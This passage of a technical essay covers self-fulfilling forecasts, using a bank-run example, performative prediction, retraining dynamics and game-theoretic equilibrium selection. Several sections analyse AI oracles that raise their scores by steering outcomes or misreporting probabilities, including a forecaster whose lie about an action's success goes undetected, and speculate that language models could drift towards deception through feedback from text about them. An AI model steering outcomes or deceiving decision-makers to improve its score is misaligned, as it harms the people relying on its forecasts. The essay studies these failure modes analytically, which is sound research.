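But a forecaster can raise the expected score as much by making an outcome more certain as by finding out what it will be. Moving the bank's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 also raises the expected score from 0.52 to 0.82. Here the newspaper has added to the danger and then described it correctly, rather than telling readers about a danger that already existed. Some depositors can now plan with confidence but would have preferred to keep their money. Even the claim about usefulness fails when the forecast is wrong, since the score-maximising report tells readers the probability is 1 when it is actually 0.946.

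Boeken and colleagues give an example in which the more predictable outcome is worse for the person who asked. A decision-maker wants to choose whichever of two actions is more likely to succeed. The first succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The forecaster's reward is the Brier score, here minus the squared error. Honest forecasts lead the decision-maker to choose the first action, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the first action succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the decision-maker chooses the second, which halves the chance of success. The second action is easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected score rises to about −0.19. Nobody will catch the lie, because the decision-maker never tries the first action.

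Useful influence can also make a forecast less accurate. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the warning works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash does not happen. If the system were scored only on the accuracy of its predictions, it would score higher when drivers ignored its warnings.

Low entropy is easier to defend as a tie-breaker between correct forecasts that lead to equally good outcomes, but few people would consider a bank run and a sound bank equally good. For the decision problem, Boeken and colleagues propose paying the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a bonus for accuracy too small to change which action is best. The forecaster and the decision-maker then have the same interests, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the chosen action. But someone has to state in advance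 what a good result is worth. For the bank, that means deciding whether to base the payment on the interests of the depositors, the shareholders or the newspaper.

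## Letting repeated retraining settle on an answer

A forecaster can arrive at a self-consistent answer without knowing how the public will react. The newspaper could publish a forecast, record how often runs follow at comparable banks, publish that frequency as its next forecast, and repeat. This procedure doesn't reward the forecaster for influencing depositors, but it still ends at one of the correct forecasts for the bank, and the first forecast determines which one.

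### Performative stability for models

In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, together with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, described this procedure for predictive models in general. Write θ for a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once somebody deploys the model. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

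θ* minimises, over all θ, the average of ℓ(z; θ) for data z from D(θ*).

A forecast for the bank is the special case where the model has one parameter, p. The general definition also covers reactions that change the model's inputs. For example, loan applicants may open or close credit lines to get a better score from a lender's classifier, even if this doesn't change their true chance of default.

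Full retraining is formally called repeated risk minimisation. The operator deploys a model, collects the data that follow, fits the best model to those data, deploys the new model and repeats. A model is stable if this procedure leaves it unchanged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that stability is therefore easy to certify, because an operator only has to refit the model on the data collected after deploying it and check whether the same model comes out. To certify that a model is performatively optimal, the operator would have to know how well every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

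Under a strictly proper scoring rule, as Treutlein and Hudson, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, note, retraining a forecast just applies f again and again. For the bank, with enough observations in each round to measure the frequency exactly, it gives these forecasts:

| First forecast | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 | After 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.157 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
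| 0.59 | 0.572 | 0.519 | 0.367 | 0.135 | 0.100 |
| 0.61 | 0.627 | 0.670 | 0.759 | 0.858 | 0.894 |
| 1.00 | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Two newspapers that start with forecasts of 0.59 and 0.61 barely disagree for the first few rounds. After 25 rounds, one reports a sound bank and the other a failing one, and both are right. The two basins of attraction meet at 0.6 because f rises with p. A forecast below 0.6 leads to a probability below f(0.6), which is 0.6, so retraining keeps the forecast below 0.6.

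The first forecast often comes from data collected before any forecast was published. In the newspaper's case, these data come from banks whose depositors saw no forecast, so the first model learns the baseline. With the baseline of 0.4 assumed earlier, retraining leads to 0.1, while a baseline of 0.65 would lead to 0.9. In this example, retraining exaggerates whatever depositors were already inclined to do.

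### When the starting point doesn't matter

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any start, if

ε < γ/β.

The constant ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they lead to are at most εd apart. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data point changes. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a larger γ means the loss rises more steeply around the best model.

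The proof follows a change through one round. Suppose the operator moves the deployed model by d. The data then shift by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεd/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between two models by at most ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is 0.5, about 14 rounds are enough to bring a model a thousand times closer to the stable one, and if ρ is 0.9, about 69 are enough.

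All of the assumptions are needed. For example, suppose the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the data point it leads to is εθ, and the loss is the product of the model and the data point, which has no curvature. Retraining after any positive θ gives −1, and retraining after −1 gives 1, so the models alternate between the two forever, however small ε is.

For the bank with squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the steepest slope of f, so ρ is 1.245 and the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee implies that only one stable point exists, so retraining can select among several only where people react too strongly for the theorem to apply. Retraining still converges for the bank, because the forecast always moves in the same direction and cannot cross the next fixed point.

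### Small steps and the stop-gradient

Developers of large models seldom refit from scratch. They use gradient descent, which takes a small step towards a lower loss each time new data arrive. In the notation of the previous section, where g is the slope of the honest forecaster's expected score, each step changes the forecast by

α g′(p)(f(p) − p),

where α is the step size. Under the quadratic score g′ is 4, so a step size of ¼ is the same as full retraining, and a smaller one covers part of the gap.

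Small steps can converge when full retraining overshoots. If f(p) = 1 − p, full retraining from 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, while moving half the distance from p to f(p) reaches the fixed point, 0.5, in one step. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough steps starting near a fixed point converge to it whenever f's slope at that point is below 1. Their condition for full retraining also requires the slope to be above −1.

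The formula omits f′(p)g(p), the gain from changing the event's probability. This term leads a score-maximiser to exaggerate at 0.9. Applying a stop-gradient to f(p) removes the term. A stop-gradient is a programming operation that passes on a quantity's value but treats its derivative as zero, so training treats the probability of a run as fixed and no longer pushes the prediction away from 0.9.

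Ordinary training has the same effect without anyone intending it. The training algorithm treats the recorded outcome as fixed and favors forecasts that would have scored better against it. But this protection against steering is easy to lose. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a system steers again if it learns to estimate the score each announcement earns and picks the announcement with the highest estimate. Selecting among learners by their accumulated loss can also bring steering back, as it did in tests by Krueger and colleagues.

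With a stop-gradient, the starting point determines which answer is selected, and the scoring rule no longer does. For any of the usual strictly proper rules, g′ is positive, so a small step always goes towards f(p) and the rule affects only the speed. The order in which the designer lists the outcomes, which mattered so much under the exponential score, also makes no difference.

Stuart Armstrong's "backwards-facing" oracle, which learns from the average of its whole record, behaves similarly. Treutlein and Hudson show that if it converges to a forecast strictly between 0 and 1, that forecast is a fixed point. But early outcomes stay in the average, so chance events in the first rounds can have lasting effects.

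### Memory and sudden jumps

Suppose conditions at the bank change slowly. We can represent this by adding a number t to the whole curve, so that the probability of a run after the announcement p is f(p) + t. Bad news about the bank's loans raises t, and a better supply of cash lowers it. Oesterheld and colleagues did not vary their example this way, so the calculations in this part are new.

A forecast p is now self-consistent when t = p − f(p). As p rises from 0 to 1, p − f(p) climbs from −0.081 to 0.054 at p = 0.3, falls to about −0.022 at p = 0.767, and climbs back to 0.054 at p = 1. There are three self-consistent forecasts when t is between −0.022 and 0.054, and only one when t is outside that range.

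Once a newspaper has settled on a forecast of 0.9, the forecast changes little at first as the supply of cash improves. At t = −0.02, retraining still keeps it at about 0.81. Just below t = −0.022, the upper two fixed points meet near 0.77 and vanish, and the forecast falls to about 0.07.

The forecast can fall slowly. If t drops from 0 to −0.03 in one step, retraining takes 27 rounds to bring the forecast from 0.9 to below 0.5, and for eleven of those rounds in a row the forecast changes by less than a percentage point per round. At t = −0.023 the same fall takes about a hundred rounds. An operator who watched only the size of the corrections could easily conclude that the system had settled near 0.77.

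If t then returns to zero, the forecast rises from 0.07 to 0.1 and stays there. It would return to the upper range only if t exceeded 0.054, where the lower two fixed points meet at 0.3 and vanish, and the forecast would then climb to 1. So two newspapers with identical banks and identical readers can publish 0.1 and 0.9 on the same day because of bad news that one bank had years ago. Depositors in this model react only to the current forecast, but the old news still affects that forecast because each retraining starts from the previous answer.

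No rule that always reports a single fixed point can avoid a jump. At t = −0.081 the only correct forecast is 0, and just above t = 0.054, with probabilities capped at 1, the only correct forecast is 1. A rule without jumps would have to pass through every number in between as t rises. But each number below 1 is correct for exactly one value of t. The rule would reach 0.3 at t = 0.054 and would later have to report 0.767, which is correct only at t = −0.022, a value t has already passed.

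A designer can choose where the jump happens. Always reporting the lowest fixed point puts it at t = 0.054, where the answer jumps from 0.3 to 1. Always reporting the highest puts it at t = −0.022, where the answer jumps between 0.067 and 0.767. A rule that uses the middle fixed point can split the jump in two, but one of the parts will still be at least 0.4, and retraining can't hold a forecast at the middle point because it is repelling.

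*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a pair of response functions that are even harder to tell apart. One raises every announced probability by a small amount, up to a ceiling, and the other lowers it by the same amount, down to a floor. If that amount is 0.01, announcing 0.5 leads to 0.51 under the first function and 0.49 under the second. Telling these apart with 95 per cent reliability takes nearly 7,000 observations at that announcement. Yet the only stable forecast is 0.99 under the first function and 0.01 under the second.

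They use the pair to prove a limit on prediction sets, which are lists of possible outcomes meant to include the true one with, say, 90 per cent probability. If the data can shift as fast as the predictor does (a sensitivity L of 1 or more), any method with a finite amount of data must sometimes list every possible outcome to guarantee that coverage at the stable point. When L is below 1, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/(1 − L)², which is four times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and a hundred times at L = 0.9. This is a worst-case result, so the problem might be much easier for a particular bank, but an operator can't know that without already knowing a lot about the response.

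### How hard it is to find a stable point

For a single probability, finding some fixed point is easy. The newspaper can test whether the frequency of runs is above or below the announced figure, and keep halving the interval in which the two must cross. Ten tests narrow the answer to within a thousandth. This search, too, selects among the fixed points, and its choice depends on where it starts. If the first test is at 0.5, the frequency is lower than the announced figure, so the search moves down and finds 0.1. If the first test is at 0.7, the frequency is higher, so the search moves up and finds 0.9.

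Models with many parameters offer no such ordering. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and they include finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. No efficient method is known for any of them, and an efficient method for one would solve them all. The paper also shows, without any unproved assumption, that every method based on refitting models needs exponentially many refits in the worst case.

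The change at ρ = 1 is abrupt. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient method for values of ρ that exceed 1 by a tiny margin, which shrinks as the required accuracy grows. These results concern the worst case in high dimensions, so they don't mean that retraining usually fails, but they rule out a general procedure for listing all the stable models so that someone could pick the best.

Adding a penalty that pulls the model towards a default value increases the curvature γ and so brings ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may destroy the meaningful equilibria. In the bank example, adding 0.25(p − 0.5)² to the squared error makes retraining converge from every start to a forecast of about 0.285, but the probability of a run is then about 0.231. The penalty has replaced three correct answers with one wrong one, whose value depends on the chosen default.

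### Mixtures of models

Stability is much easier to achieve if the operator may choose at random among several models. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) define a mixture of models as stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture brings about. They then use no-regret algorithms, a large family of learning methods whose regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, measured on the same data.

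Their theorem applies when someone runs any such algorithm for T rounds, keeps all T models, and deploys one of them at random each time. On average, the best single model beats this mixture by no more than the regret divided by T. For squared and logarithmic losses, this amount falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. The theorem places no restriction on how people respond, so it covers responses with jumps, which are common wherever somebody acts on a cutoff. In Wisconsin, schools gave extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a threshold, and the pupils' actual chances changed abruptly at that point.

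The drawback is that "stable" has a weaker meaning here. The newspaper that mixed 0.49 and 0.50 at the bank with the deposit guarantee counts as stable because no single figure fits its whole record appreciably better, even though each announcement is far from the true risk. Treutlein and Hudson use a stricter standard of regret, which the newspaper's mixture would fail. Their standard compares the forecaster with an expert who sees each announcement and knows how people respond to it. Under some continuity conditions, this regret per round goes to zero only if the average gap between forecast and probability does too.

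Mixtures also enlarge the selection problem, because they raise the number of stable answers at the original bank from three to infinitely many. A newspaper could announce 0.1 and 0.9 in any proportion. Each announcement is the best possible forecast for the outcomes it leads to, so no single figure can beat the mixture. The algorithm's history determines which stable answer the newspaper uses.

In practice, the number of deployments may matter more than the amount of data. A social media company can gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but might replace its model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) describe a method that repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible models. For a model with d parameters and a permitted error of ε, it needs about d log(1/ε) deployments, ignoring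 smaller factors. With 100 parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 700 deployments, compared with about a million under the general guarantee for no-regret learning with convex losses. They also prove that, when high accuracy is required, no method can do much better in the worst case.

If ρ is at most 1, the operator can get a single stable model by averaging the parameters of the mixture this method produces. If ρ is above 1, the average may not be stable. At the bank, for example, the average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, but predicting 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.476.

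### Stable models that perform badly

Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors showed that a stable model is close to the optimal one when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is strongly curved and does not change too fast with the data. Under those conditions, an operator who retrains until the model settles loses little performance compared with the optimal model.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows how badly retraining can turn out when the conditions hold only loosely. In its example, deploying the model θ leads to the data point z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −10 and 10, ρ is 0.75, so retraining must converge to zero. But the operator's actual loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero and lowest at −10 and 10.

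Suppose the operator starts with a model of 10, which has a loss of −25. On the data collected there, a model of 7.5 would have a loss of about −28, so retraining switches to it. The data then shift, and the actual loss is about −14. Every later round is also expected to lower the loss but raises it instead, until the operator reaches the worst possible model and has no reason to leave it.

Perdomo's calibrated forecasts that explain none of the variation in outcomes come from a similar example. If the forecaster announces a probability p of up to 0.5, the event's actual probability is p + 0.01, and if p is higher, it is p − 0.01, so no single announcement is correct. Retraining from 0.3 raises the forecast by 0.01 each round until it reaches 0.5, after which it alternates between 0.50 and 0.51. A forecaster who mixes 0.5 with a slightly higher figure passes the calibration tests, but the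 event is then a coin toss, and the mean squared error is ¼. Announcing 0 or 1 would reduce the error to about 0.01.

Whether that makes the coin toss a bad result depends on the event. For a bank run, announcing 0 would be more accurate than the coin toss and better for depositors, but announcing 1 would be as accurate as announcing 0 and ruinous.

### Several predictors at once

Banks, funds and newspapers often forecast the same event, and if each has little influence, none gains much by steering the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson model a prediction market whose overall forecast is a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. Under the quadratic score, a trader with 1 per cent of the weight would misreport the bank's risk by at most about 0.6 percentage points in equilibrium. If no trader has more than 1 per cent of the weight, the market's forecast is close to self-consistent. But at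 the bank it could be close to 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and the equilibrium condition does not determine which.

Forecasters who each have little influence on an outcome can have a large influence together. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study forecasters whose predictions push the outcome the opposite way, as might happen when hedge funds trade on similar price forecasts. Under mild conditions their model has exactly one stable combination of forecasts, which is also optimal, so there is no choice to make among several answers. The forecasters converge to it if they correct their models in small enough steps. But for any fixed step size, some level of total influence makes the forecasts chaotic, so that two nearly identical starting points can lead to forecasts that repeatedly come together and separate.

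A simplified version explains the instability. Suppose the outcome is a − Λp, where p is the common forecast and Λ is the forecasters' total influence, and each forecaster closes a fraction η of the gap between forecast and outcome in each round. The error is then multiplied by 1 − η(1 + Λ) each round. With η = 0.1, it shrinks as long as Λ is below 19. Above 19, the forecasters together overcorrect so much that the error grows, and each new forecaster who joins with the same small step size makes it grow faster.

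### Reaching a fixed point without looking for one

Building a predictor that never considers its own influence might not prevent it from drifting to a fixed point. Writers on AI safety have found several ways this could happen to the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine whose only purpose is to answer questions about the future.

The simplest way to make a machine's answers follow the same path as retraining, without changing its parameters, is to use it repeatedly. The operators ask about the bank, publish the answer and ask again the next day. The machine treats yesterday's published forecast as a fact about the world, like interest rates or the weather, and predicts what depositors will do after reading it. Two machines that have no information about themselves can follow this path jointly if each receives the other's announcements.

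The machine can also reach a self-consistent answer if it has learned that another system's forecasts nearly always come true. Suppose it is constructing a story in which that system will advise the bank's depositors. A story in which the forecast fails seems implausible, so the machine revises the forecast. The new forecast changes what the depositors do in the story, so the machine has to revise it again. This process can stop at a story in which the forecast comes true, but it might never stop, because a change that makes one part of the story more plausible can make another part less so.

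A machine might also simulate itself, with each copy simulating another, until one runs out of computing power and returns nothing. The copy above it then predicts the world without a forecast, in which the bank's risk is 0.4. The next copy up gets 0.355 by predicting the world in which the newspaper prints 0.4, and the copies above that get 0.304, 0.250 and 0.199. The available memory determines the number of layers, and therefore how close the final answer comes to 0.1.

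None of these routes requires a goal, but they all require information about forecasts to get back to the model, either through its data or through its own reasoning. A model trained once on old records and then asked a single question would have less opportunity to drift, unless its reasoning revises forecasts and consequences until they agree.

Language models might form a loop of this kind with the text that people write about them. A model learns from text that includes predictions about AI behaviour. If it imitates the behaviour described, people will write about that behaviour, and later models will learn from what they write. Farina and Perdomo list language modelling among the areas with such feedback, although their results are theorems, not experiments on text. In principle, the loop could produce either trustworthy or deceptive systems, depending on which the text described.

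Establishing this would require evidence that, over some range, an increase in the predicted rate of deception produces a larger increase in the actual rate, since there cannot be two self-consistent outcomes otherwise. Training a model on predictions of bad behaviour and observing that it behaves worse would show only that the response function rises, and the bank's curve would rise even if it had a single fixed point. An experimenter could test for the larger increase by training models on two different collections of text, having people or other models describe the resulting behaviour, training again on the descriptions, and checking whether the two lines of models keep behaving differently. If they converge, the difference between the original texts had only a temporary effect.

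### Whether an accidental choice is safer

Treutlein and Hudson argue that an oracle with a stop-gradient is preferable to one that maximises its score. It reports what it believes and does not optimise its choice among fixed points, so no goal that its designers failed to control determines the result. Such an oracle could also be safer, they say, if the only fixed point is safe or if a randomly chosen one is likely to be. They think an oracle that predicts only things it cannot influence would be safer than either of these.

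The bank example gives the argument mixed support. If every first forecast from 0 to 1 were equally likely, retraining would end at 0.1 in 60 per cent of cases and at 0.9 in the rest, for an average run probability of 0.42. The system that maximises the quadratic score makes a run 94.6 per cent likely, which is far worse. If the curve is lowered by 0.013, however, the score-maximiser reduces the probability to about 0.07, while retraining from a random start gives an average of about 0.34. Retraining has no goal, so it doesn't try to cause or prevent a run. The size of a basin of attraction depends on how depositors respond to forecasts, not on how much they would lose.

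The argument is stronger for a very capable system with a wide choice of answers. A score-maximiser that searches through millions of possible messages may find a rare one with an extreme effect on its readers, just as Armstrong's oracle found the tiny region where cheating raised its score. Retraining that starts from an ordinary forecast and makes modest corrections is unlikely to reach such a message. This advantage shrinks if the system searches hard for self-consistency, because a message that compels people to make it true is also self-consistent. Treutlein and Hudson concede that an oracle with a stop-gradient may influence outcomes to find a fixed point, with bad consequences.

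Accidents can also be correlated. If a thousand newspapers each drew a separate starting value, about 400 would end up announcing that a run was likely. If they all bought the same system with the same starting value, there would be a 40 per cent chance that all their banks were in danger at once. The average number of banks in danger is the same in both cases, but a banking system can survive the failure of some of its banks more easily than the failure of all of them.

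Someone who understands the procedure can also choose the outcome deliberately. An owner who has bet against the bank can get the result they want by setting the first forecast to 0.61 and then retraining honestly, and every later forecast will pass an audit for accuracy. An operator who wants to protect depositors can set the first forecast to 0.59 or lower, though 0.59 is so close to 0.6 that a small error in measuring the curve could change the outcome.

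## Letting small uncertainty and noise decide

Economists face the same problem in games, many of which have several Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Players who all expect a particular equilibrium have good reason to play it, so a public prediction of it would come true. With retraining, the equilibrium reached would depend on the first forecast, but economists have tried to work out which one will be played from the players' payoffs. Two of their methods add a little uncertainty, either about the players' circumstances or about whether they will act as expected.

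### The better outcome and the safer one

The standard example is the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters each decide, without talking, whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare. The payoffs below come from a game in Bergin and Lipman (1996), *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*.

| One hunter's payoff | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
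| Hunts stag | 8 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 4 | 6 |

The players are in equilibrium if both hunt stag or if both hunt hare. In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to compare such equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Here, hunting stag together is payoff dominant because it gives each player 8 instead of 6.

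Risk dominance compares what each player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses 4, and one who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 6. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 16 for stag and 36 for hare, and the larger product makes hare risk dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the one that yields more on average when the other hunter is equally likely to choose either animal. Stag then yields 4 and hare yields 5. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter will do so with a probability above 0.6.

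Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when it conflicts with risk dominance. That priority is hard to accept for large groups. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford 1997) describes a hunt in which the stag pays 2 if everyone takes part and nothing otherwise, while a hare always pays 1. A hunter should join the stag hunt only if the chance that all the others will join is above 50 per cent. If each of the others is 90 per cent likely to join, a pair of hunters should go after the stag. In a group of fifteen, the chance that all fourteen others join is only 23 per cent, so a hunter should choose the hare, even though the payoffs in the two equilibria are the same.

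### How private information removes the choice

Suppose the bank's depositors each decide whether to leave their money in. Leaving it in pays θ − 1 + l, where θ is the strength of the bank and l is the share of other depositors who leave theirs in. Withdrawing pays 0. If everyone knows θ, depositors stay when it is above 1 and withdraw when it is below 0, whatever they expect the others to do. When θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one with a run and one without.

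Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, analyze these payoffs when nobody knows θ exactly. In a global game, each player sees a slightly different estimate of the circumstances. Suppose each depositor's estimate equals θ plus a separate, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and nobody had prior information about θ.

A depositor whose estimate is below 0 withdraws, whatever she thinks the others will do. A depositor whose estimate is 0.05 thinks any other depositor has a 36 per cent chance of having an estimate below 0 and so of withdrawing. Even if everyone with an estimate of 0 or more stays, her expected payoff from staying is 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.31, so she withdraws too. The same reasoning leads everyone with an estimate below about 0.148 to withdraw, which in turn gives depositors with estimates up to 0.245 a reason to withdraw. Repeating the argument raises the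 cutoff to 0.314, then 0.363, and eventually towards 0.5.

The argument also works from the top down. Depositors with estimates above 1 stay, so those above 0.852 stay, then those above 0.755, and so on down to 0.5. The only remaining plan is to withdraw if the estimate is below 0.5 and stay if it is above.

The cutoff of ½ does not depend on how large the errors are. A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff k expects half of the others to have lower estimates and withdraw. She expects to get k − ½ by staying, so she is indifferent only if k is ½. If the errors become a thousand times smaller, the cutoff stays the same, but with no errors at all there would be two equilibria again.

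van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, first proved a result of this kind, for games with two players and two choices. As the errors vanish, the players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. For many players who each choose between two actions, Morris and Shin give a shortcut. Each player can treat every possible share of the others as equally likely and choose the best action on that assumption.

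The argument needs a possible state of the bank in which withdrawing is best whatever other depositors do, and another in which staying is best whatever they do. Without these extremes, the two sequences cannot start. The argument also assumes that each depositor is more willing to stay when others stay.

When a model has a single answer, an economist can work out how a policy would change it. Morris and Shin do this for lenders deciding whether to renew a loan to a project. A loan pays 1 if the project survives, and a lender who pulls out gets collateral worth κ. The project fails if the share of lenders who pull out exceeds θ/10, where θ has a standard normal distribution. When lenders' errors about θ are very small, the project fails whenever θ is below 10κ. Raising the collateral from 0 to 0.1 therefore lowers the loan's expected value, before θ is known, from 0.50 to about 0.24. Lenders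 recover more if the project fails, but they are also much more willing to pull out.

### What a public forecast brings back

Suppose a newspaper also publishes an estimate of the bank's strength, which everybody reads. Let y be the published figure, τ the standard deviation of its error and σ the standard deviation of the private errors. Each depositor combines the two figures and stays if the combined estimate exceeds a cutoff κ. Morris and Shin find that κ must satisfy

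κ = Φ(√γ (κ − y)), where γ = (σ²/τ⁴)(σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The equation has one solution if γ is at most 2π, or about 6.28. Above that, it has several for some values of y.

With private errors of 0.1, there is a single equilibrium only if τ is above about 0.17. A published figure can therefore bring back multiple equilibria even if it is noticeably less accurate than each depositor's own information. If τ is 0.1 and the published figure is 0.5, the possible cutoffs are exactly 0.5 and values very close to 0 and 1. The same bank, with the same information, might then keep or lose nearly all its depositors.

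This happens because each depositor knows that the others have read the same published figure. A depositor with a pessimistic private estimate will attribute part of the pessimism to chance and assume that most others have estimates closer to the published figure. If she expects them to keep their money in the bank, she can do the same, so withdrawals don't spread from depositors with low estimates to those with slightly higher ones.

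Public information has a disproportionate effect even when the equilibrium is unique. With σ at 0.1 and τ at 0.2, γ is about 3.5. A small fall in the published figure then affects a depositor who is undecided at 0.5 about fifteen times as much as its information about the bank would justify, because she also expects it to scare other depositors. Morris and Shin suggest that this may explain why financial markets seem to overreact when a central bank announces something everyone already knew.

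This limits how far global games can help the newspaper choose among forecasts. Private doubts might leave only one answer as long as nobody publishes anything. But a published probability of a run is also public information, and it concerns what depositors most want to know about each other.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that a single answer survives in games with any number of players and actions, provided that each player's best action rises with the others' actions. But they also show that which answer survives may depend on fine details of the private errors. In Morris and Shin's account of a currency crisis with many small traders and one large one, the outcome depends on whether the large trader is better or worse informed than the rest. Two analysts who agreed about every payoff could still predict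 opposite outcomes if they disagreed about the errors, and as the errors shrink it becomes harder to find out which analyst is right.

### Selection by rare mistakes

The other method keeps the circumstances certain and lets people make occasional mistakes. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Peyton Young, in separate work the same year, studied populations that play a game repeatedly. In each round, people usually choose what would have been best against the previous round's choices. With a small probability ε, a person does something else, which economists call a mutation.

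Suppose 100 hunters play the game in the table, each against all the others. Without mutations, a population that all hunts stag or all hunts hare never changes. With mutations, an all-stag population tips to hare if at least 40 hunters switch in the same round, while an all-hare population needs at least 61 to tip to stag. Both events are very unlikely, but the second is far less likely, so as ε shrinks towards zero, the share of time the population spends hunting hare approaches 100 per cent. Equilibria that keep a positive share of the time in this limit are called stochastically stable.

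So the starting point eventually stops mattering, but this may take a very long time. If each hunter errs in 1 per cent of rounds, ten hunters who begin with stag will take about 500,000 rounds to switch to hare, and a hundred hunters will take more than 10⁵⁰. In any large population that changes its choices this way, the first forecast determines what happens over any period of practical interest.

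Bergin and Lipman dispute the assumption that mistakes are equally common everywhere. If mutations represent experiments, people who earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to try anything else, while people hunting hares might well experiment in the hope of doing better. If hare hunters still depart from their usual choice 1 per cent of the time, but stag hunters do so less than about once in a thousand rounds, the long-run answer changes from hare to stag.

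They prove that any long-run pattern that is possible without mutations can be approximated with small mutation rates, if the rates may differ between states. To change which equilibrium is selected, the rates must approach zero at different speeds. If one rate were just a constant multiple of the other, both would shrink in proportion, and selection would still depend on the number of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. Whether real mistakes behave this way is an empirical question. Without some account of why people make mistakes, the selected equilibrium depends as much on assumptions about mistakes as on payoffs.

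### The bank's forecast under constant small shocks

A similar analysis applies to the newspaper's three correct forecasts. The calculations here are new. Suppose the newspaper adjusts its forecast continuously towards the observed probability of a run, while small random shocks push the forecast up or down:

dp = (f(p) − p) dt + s dW.

Time t is in weeks, and s is the standard deviation of the shocks that accumulate over a week. The term dW stands for Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous noise.

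To leave 0.1 for good, the forecast must rise to 0.6 against a pull back toward 0.1. The barrier to this move is the area between the response curve and the diagonal from 0.1 to 0.6, which is 1.5 times the integral of (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), or about 0.0172. The corresponding barrier between 0.6 and 0.9 is about 0.0044. When the shocks are small, the average wait to cross a barrier B grows in proportion to e^(2B/s²), so a barrier four times as high takes far longer to cross.

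With weekly shocks of 0.05, the standard approximation implies that the forecast takes about 740 weeks (fourteen years) on average to leave 0.9, and about 16 million weeks (roughly 300,000 years) to leave 0.1. In the long run the forecast is near 0.1 more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Without noise, retraining ended there from only 60 per cent of the starting points.

This result is good for depositors, but the move to 0.1 may take longer than their lifetimes. If the shocks are 0.02 instead of 0.05, the average wait to leave 0.9 is over a billion years. Making the newspaper's measurements more precise strengthens the long-run preference for 0.1 but also delays the move there indefinitely. A newspaper that learned from a growing record might never move from 0.9 to 0.1, because its shocks would shrink as the record grew.

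The selected answer is also sensitive to the curve. If worse news about the bank's loans raises the whole curve by 0.016, the two barriers become equal, and the long-run forecast jumps from about 0.13 to about 0.94 as the curve passes that point. Every rule of this kind must have a jump somewhere, and noise has moved it uncomfortably close to the original curve.

The shocks also need not be equally large everywhere. If they were slightly more than twice as large below 0.6 as above it, crossing from 0.1 would become easier than crossing from 0.9, and the long-run answer would be that a run is probable. A constant factor is enough here, unlike in Bergin and Lipman's model, because doubling the size of the shocks divides the effective barrier by four. Perhaps calm depositors are more easily startled than frightened ones, and an analyst would have to measure this before saying which forecast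 the noise selects.

### What groups do in the laboratory

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran the best-known test of payoff dominance in 1990. Crawford describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds, and after each round the experimenters announced the lowest effort. A player earned, in dollars,

0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort) + 0.6.

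Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Each player earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

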